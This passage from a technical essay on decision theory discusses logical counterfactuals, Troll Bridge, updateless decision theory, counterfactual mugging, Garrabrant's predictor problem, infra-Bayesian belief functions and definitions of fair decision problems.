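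Demski suggests selling the package as a single contract that nobody can split. It would pay out only after the agent had crossed, and return the money if the agent stayed. A trader who relied on the proof and bet on an explosion would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge exploded. If the agent crossed safely, the trader would lose money, however valid the proof seemed. In most cases, a proved consequence does occur when the agent acts, so the contract's price would soon match the proof.

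This change is radical because it drops the usual ratio formula for conditional probability even for actions with positive probability. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition when it requires dividing by zero, but as far as Demski knew, they accept it everywhere else. He thought somebody might once have worked out a similar contract for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it. In the discussion that followed, he said his own version sounded like "a huge hack."

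The contracts would probably need the chicken rule, which caused the trouble at the bridge. Demski thinks it would be harmless here. The agent might now cross either because the rule fired or because the contracts favoured crossing. The second is a good reason to cross, so the agent can't infer an explosion from the crossing alone.

A commenter objected that the troll could adapt by blowing up the bridge if X, the system that the agent's counterfactual reasoning follows, is inconsistent. If X resembles ordinary logic, the agent can go through the original proof inside X and will again refuse to cross. Keeping the counterfactuals separate from PA is therefore not enough. They must also lack some feature the proof needs, and nobody has identified one that a good reasoner could do without. Demski replied that his counterfactuals obey too few rules to support the proof, but he agreed that even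 a learner with no built-in logic could become vulnerable if it came to trust something like PA strongly enough.

The same commenter doubted that learning could solve the problem, because whether the agent ever crossed would still depend on its starting beliefs, as it did for the reinforcement learner. The commenter added that if nobody can find the mistake in the Troll Bridge proof, it is unclear why a good learner should avoid making it. Demski conceded that his proposal makes it permissible for a rational agent to cross but doesn't rule out the agent that refuses, and he had no proposal that would. He wanted a stronger result, since he regards the probabilistic agent's refusal as a real error.

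Demski also wanted to know whether agents of each kind would keep their decision theory if they could rewrite themselves. A permissive agent that expects to meet predictors should want to change, because it would do better as a one-boxer. Demski suspected that restrictive agents would be more stable, but he had no proof. Eisenstat had proved a similar stability theorem for another agent, but it assumed that the agent gets feedback about actions it didn't take. A lone agent never gets such feedback, though an AI system with a human supervisor might. Demski imagined the supervisor correcting only the expectations that looked badly wrong.

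Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that logical inductors might have reasonable beliefs about what would follow from impossible suppositions, but left the question open. Readers of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the missing mathematics and whether Demski still found the approach promising, but no one answered them there. One reader said he had a simple theory of logical counterfactuals that would let an agent cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but that it had no account of learning and he hadn't fully formalised it.

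The auction-based agents that Demski developed with Oesterheld and Conitzer in 2023 avoid the problem in Newcomb's case by defining no reward for untaken actions. The physical hypothesis therefore can't be defended with claims about the reward an untaken action would have brought. But Oesterheld and colleagues require the agent, roughly speaking, to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, so their standard doesn't allow it to refuse experiments it considers too dangerous.

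## Updateless choice and what experiments cannot teach

The learners described so far judge an action by what follows when they take it. They therefore get no evidence when an environment rewards what an agent *would* have done in a situation that never arose. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A predictor that never errs tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules. The coin has landed tails, and the agent will never meet the predictor again.

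CDT and EDT both refuse, because paying now costs $100 and brings nothing back. Before the toss, the comparison came out the other way:

Pay if asked: ½ × 10,000 + ½ × (−100) = 4,950

Refuse if asked: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) keeps to the earlier comparison after the coin has landed. Let π be a policy, h a complete history of what might happen, and P the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it observed anything. If x is what the agent then observes, the rule is:

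UDT: choose the π that maximises Σ P(h | π) × U(h), then take the action π(x)

An agent that updates would instead choose the action a that maximises Σ P(h | a, x) × U(h). In UDT, the observation doesn't change the probabilities and only determines which part of the policy the agent carries out. The formula doesn't define "given π", so UDT still needs an account of logical counterfactuals.

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares defined it, also pays, since it doesn't condition on the observation either. But it chooses one output at a time, which can go wrong. Suppose a predictor shows the agent a coin toss and offers three buttons. C always pays $3. A and B each pay $4 if the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. An agent with no idea what it would have pressed after the other result gives each button a one-third chance, values A and B at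 about $1.33 each, and presses C. Once it knows that it always presses C, it values A and B at $0, so it keeps pressing C. UDT compares complete policies, so it presses A (or B) whichever way the coin lands and gets $4.

### When the act and its reward fall in different cases

Scott Garrabrant's 2017 account of the agent that takes $5 forever included a second obstacle, which exploration doesn't remove. In each round, the agent can take 5 or 10. There is also a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the agent knows and a predictor doesn't. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a bonus of 100 times the probability the predictor gives to its taking the 5 had the bit been 0. The predictor is far more powerful than the agent. It can work out exactly what the agent would do if someone fed it either value of the bit, including when it would explore. Leaving out a scaling factor, the four policies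 bring:

| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 5 on 0 and 10 on 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 10 on 0 and 5 on 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

Another agent uses a logical inductor, sees the bit before it chooses, and learns from the result of each round. When the bit is 0 there is no bonus, so it learns that the 10 brings 10 and the 5 brings 5. When the bit is 1, the 10 brings 10 + 100q and the 5 brings 5 + 100q, where q is the predictor's forecast. Nothing the agent does in this round affects q, because q concerns what it would have done with the other bit. The 10 is better by 5 in both cases, so the agent converges on taking the 10 almost always and averages about 10.

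LIEDT learned to two-box because the predictor did not foresee its exploration, but this predictor foresees every exploratory action. The agent fails here because what it does when the bit is 0 determines whether it gets the 100 when the bit is 1, so the action and the reward never occur in the same round.

This assumes that exploring with one value of the bit is independent of exploring with the other. If one trigger would force the agent to take the 5 whichever value the bit had, then every time it explored by taking the 5 with bit 1, it would also get the bonus. An agent that judged actions only by its explored rounds, as LICDT does, would learn to take the 5 when the bit is 1 and the 10 when it is 0, which is the worst policy in the table.

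Garrabrant grants that the problem looks contrived but thinks the pattern is everywhere. Someone with nothing to hide may still decline to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that their silence reveals nothing when they do have a secret. He also says poker is all about this.

### Trying whole policies

The obvious remedy is to experiment with policies instead of actions. Before it sees the bit, the agent picks one of the four policies at random, and it attributes the round's payoff to that policy. Garrabrant's predictor would foresee the pick, so rounds under the best policy would yield 5 or 110, and rounds under "always take 10" would yield 10. Twenty rounds under each policy would usually be enough to distinguish an average of 57.5 from an average of 10.

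With a weaker predictor, the same experiment can mislead. If the predictor can't foresee the draw and goes by the agent's general habits, q is the same whichever policy is on trial, and the 10 again looks better by 5. The agent then has to keep to a policy until the forecast catches up, which takes, say, k rounds. Suppose the agent values each round at a fraction γ of the one before. Changing from "always take 10" to the best policy loses 2.5 a round on average until the forecast responds and gains 47.5 a round afterwards, so it is worthwhile if γᵏ is above 5%. For an agent with γ = 0.99, this means k can be at most 298. If the predictor is slower than that, the agent would rather have the 10s, even if it were certain how the forecast works.

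Another difficulty remains however much data the agent collects. Suppose the trials succeed, and the agent knows that one policy averages 57.5 and another 10. It then sees that today's bit is 0. If the predictor judges each round separately by working out what the agent would do in it, taking the 10 instead of the 5 gains the agent 5 today and doesn't reduce later payoffs. An agent that updates on the bit therefore has no use for the averages it learned. It must already be updateless to act on them. Only a predictor that remembers past rounds would give an ordinary self-interested agent a reason to take the 5, because today's choice would then affect later bonuses.

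An agent can't even run trials in a one-off mugging. It might learn enough about predictors from other situations to be confident that it faces a mugging now, but CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay even when they know all the rules. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski concedes that none of his proposals for learning counterfactual expectations deals with counterfactual mugging, and that the theorem he hoped for about agents keeping their decision theory would have to exclude such problems.

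### No prior to return to

So far the agent has been updateless about an observation. In *logical* counterfactual mugging, the predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid on finding it odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit assigns each answer a probability of 50% and values the paying policy at $4,950, as before. The agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd.

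For a Bayesian with a coin, going back is easy. The prior is a list of possible worlds with weights. Seeing tails rules out some of the worlds, but the agent can keep the old list and go on calculating with it. A logical inductor has no such list, and its later prices are not its earlier prices conditioned on a new theorem. Garrabrant mentions an earlier construction, *universal inductors*, as an attempt to supply a prior of this kind, and says it doesn't work for this purpose. (In his own formal version of the second obstacle, the bits are statements that PA can neither prove nor refute, with truth values chosen at random. They behave like coin tosses that the inductor learns about as if they were theorems.)

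The agent could use an earlier day's prices, much as Demski's agent lets an early stage of its inductor choose a policy for the later stages. But there may be no day on which the agent is still ignorant of the digit and already knows what follows from each policy, because it learns both by the same kind of reasoning. Rewinding an inductor to draw a logical graph had the same problem. Observations don't raise it, since an agent can work out what a policy would bring without seeing how a coin lands. Taylor intends her policy-dependent source code to be updateless about observations but not about logic, which avoids the problem but leaves the logical mugging unsolved.

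Hebbar's logical do-operator gets the hitchhiker to pay, but it doesn't help here. The digit isn't downstream of the agent's choice, so the agent doesn't forget it. To make the agent pay, Hebbar would have to add an earlier commitment covering logical facts, which again requires a point in time at which to make it.

### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing in 2020, is another approach to updateless choice about observations. It assumes that the world is too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe fully, especially if the world contains predictors that model the agent. A hypothesis is therefore a *set* of probability distributions, which may specify some features of the world and leave others open. The agent values a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, as if an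 opponent, called Murphy, chose the distribution.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the basic object and its update. An *affine measure* consists of a probability distribution μ over histories, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a payoff function f the value λE_μ(f) + b. When the agent observes an event L, the measure changes as follows, before a final rescaling:

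(λμ, b) → (λμ restricted to L, b + the value that λμ gave to the histories outside L)

A Bayesian update would drop the histories outside L, but this update keeps their value in the offset. Suppose the agent sees tails in the original mugging, with λ = 1 and b = 0. (The theory needs payoffs between 0 and 1, but rescaling them doesn't affect the comparison.) Under the paying policy, the heads branch was worth ½ × 10,000, so the offset becomes 5,000. The tails branch contributes ½ × (−100), for a total of 4,950. Under the refusing policy, both parts are zero, so the agent still wants to pay after updating on tails. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves in general that if the agent prefers one of two continuations after an observation, it would also have preferred that one beforehand. It also proves that for a set of environments that may depend on the policy, the agent picks the policy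 with the best worst case, and that with a single such environment it does exactly what UDT does.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal problems

The same work sorts decision problems by how much the world may depend on a policy. A *belief function* Θ assigns to each policy π, including policies that cover only some situations, a set Θ(π) of affine measures over the histories π can produce. It counts as a hypothesis if it meets nine conditions, most of them technical. Three kinds of hypothesis then differ as follows:

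- *Causal*: for every π and every measure M in Θ(π), one can pick a single measure from the set of each policy, with M as the pick for π, so that the picks agree wherever one policy extends another.
- *Pseudocausal*: if a measure (m, b) is in Θ(π), and π′ could also produce every history to which m gives weight, then (m, b) is in Θ(π′).
- *Acausal*: no further condition.

The causal condition requires that every measure could have come from a fixed environment that responds to actions but does not depend on the policy. The pseudocausal condition allows the world to depend on the policy, but not on what the policy would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

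Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal. The paying policy leads half the time to a history in which the agent pays on tails. The refusing policy can't produce that history, so the pseudocausality condition imposes no requirement here. Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail are pseudocausal for similar reasons, and so is Garrabrant's second obstacle if one treats the bit as an observation.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor fails the pseudocausal condition. Suppose the first box holds $100 when full and the other box holds $1. An agent that always two-boxes finds the first box empty and gets $1. A second agent would one-box if the first box were full and two-box if it were empty, so its policy is consistent with the same history. The pseudocausal condition therefore requires that history to be possible for the second agent too, even though the predictor would have filled its box. Adding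 the history lowers that agent's worst case from $100 to $1. Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver fails in the same way, since being left in the desert is consistent with a policy of paying if rescued.

Perfect prediction causes trouble when an agent must make a good situation worse for that situation to arise, as in transparent Newcomb. A false prediction then keeps the agent from ever reaching the only situation in which it could prove the prediction wrong. If the predictor has even a small chance of error, the agent will sometimes see a full box, and the problem becomes pseudocausal. Perfect prediction does no harm when an agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it, as when it refuses a blackmailer.

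The theory can turn any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent causal one by adding an imaginary infinite reward called *Nirvana*. Each possible policy gets its own fixed environment, which predicts that the agent will follow that policy and sends it to Nirvana if it doesn't. Murphy, who wants the agent to do badly, therefore has to choose the environment whose prediction is correct. Nirvana has much the same effect as the chicken rule, since it gives the agent a reason to take any action that the environment has ruled out. The method fails in the acausal cases because the agent never reaches the situation in which it would depart from the predicted policy.

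### What can be learned

An agent that finds an empty box in every round can't tell whether a predictor is misjudging it or the box is always empty. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* defines the regret of a policy as the gap between its worst-case value and the best that any policy could guarantee on the same hypothesis. A family of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a way to choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that regret on every hypothesis in the family shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, meaning as the agent becomes more patient. If a family is learnable, an agent that starts with a prior over it and plans optimally will learn it.

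One of the nine conditions limits how far ahead a predictor may look. Changing what a policy does in the distant future must have little effect on what happens now. A repeated Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the predictor fills the box for anyone who will one-box for the next 100 rounds. It doesn't if the predictor fills the box only for those who will one-box forever, a rule that no finite trial could reveal.

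A pseudocausal problem isn't necessarily learnable. The verdicts in *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* assume that the agent already has the right hypothesis, which is described there as a kind of cheating. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* sets up repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging for a learning agent, and a theorem shows that a simplified form of the theory agrees with FDT on any pseudocausal problem repeated often enough. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and report that it one-boxes. But their program handles only problems without changing states, and in the ordinary Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing before it chooses, so this result doesn't test the updateless part of the theory.

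Defenders see pseudocausality as a natural limit. No real agent is certain which problem it faces, so if it observes something to which a hypothesis assigned zero probability, it should drop that hypothesis and stop following the policy it recommended. One critic replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems anyway. One defender suspected that this could be proved impossible, but offered no proof. Either way, the theory is updateless about observations, but *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* left for later how an infra-Bayesian agent should treat the output of a theorem-prover, and the theory gives no answer to the logical mugging.

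### Acting on beliefs one knows to be false

An agent that pays after seeing tails gives up $100 for a reward it knows it will never get. MacAskill's objection about the bomb, that someone certain of what each option yields should take the better one, applies here too. Paying is the better policy whenever the prior probability of heads is above about 1%, so even an agent that thought heads very unlikely still pays after seeing tails.

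The logical version is stranger because an odd digit of π could never have been even, whereas a coin that landed tails could have landed heads. The choice of starting point also matters a great deal, because a logical inductor may hold absurd beliefs on any finite number of days. If its early prices gave "1 + 1 = 3" a 2% chance, an agent that chose using those prices would have to pay a mugger who says he would have rewarded it if 1 + 1 had been 3.

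The usual reply appeals to *reflective stability*. A decision theory is reflectively stable if an agent that follows it wouldn't choose to replace it. An agent in Garrabrant's problem expects to average 10 before it learns the bit, and can see that a different rule would average 57.5. It would give up as much as 47.5 a round to bind itself to that rule. Garrabrant considers the wish to self-modify a bad sign for any decision theory, and a worse sign for our understanding of what the theory would lead an agent to do, since the agent may stop using the theory.

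A causal decision theorist can accept the binding and still call the payment a mistake, as with the hitchhiker. Hebbar finds it odd that the right act should depend on whether one remembered to commit beforehand. The complaint is reasonable if the agent had the chance to commit. But if the coin landed before the agent existed, or before it could rewrite itself, there was never a time when it didn't know the result and wanted to be bound, so stability gives it no reason to pay. The stability argument supports ignoring only what an agent learns after it could first have bound itself.

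This restriction helps with logic because it settles how absurd a prior the agent should return to. The agent uses the beliefs it had when it could first choose its own rules, and by then it should be sure that 1 + 1 isn't 3. It would still have to use those beliefs to choose in advance a response to every theorem it might later prove, and nobody has shown how a logical inductor could do that well.

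An idealised version of the infra-Bayesian theory gives a partial result for observations. In this version, an agent that faces a pseudocausal problem and can bind itself beforehand always has a best policy that doesn't involve binding itself. EDT lacks this property in XOR blackmail, where its only best policy is to bind itself to refuse, and CDT lacks it in Newcomb's problem. However, the idealised version reacts abruptly to tiny changes in probability, and its developer thinks this makes it incompatible with learning.

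### Whether paying for unobserved behaviour is unfair

One could excuse the agent that always takes the 10 by arguing that no environment should reward what an agent never did. Definitions of fairness differ on whether a fair environment can do this.

| Standard | Does a problem that pays for unobserved behaviour pass? |
|---|---|
| Action-determined | No. On heads, the payoff depends on an act the agent never performs. |
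| Decision-determined, as Yudkowsky first worded it | No, read literally. On heads, the agent never faces the decision to pay. |
| Outcome depends on what the agent does or would do | Yes. |
| Extensional | Yes, if what an agent "does" means its whole policy. Otherwise no. |
| Demski's fairness for logical inductors | No. Among rounds with bit 1, two agents that both take the 10 can get 110 and 10. |
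| Pseudocausal | Yes, if the unobserved situation had some chance of arising. |

The standards that exclude these problems all describe the agent by its actual acts or its probabilities for them, while those that admit them describe it by its policy. Under Demski's standard, a learner that scores one action at a time is therefore excused for doing badly on them. That excuse is weak for Garrabrant's predictor, which treats all agents with the same policy alike, because an agent that tried different policies could discover the difference between 10 and 57.5 in a few dozen rounds. The excuse is stronger in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, where an agent that always finds the box empty never gets to show what it would do with a full one.
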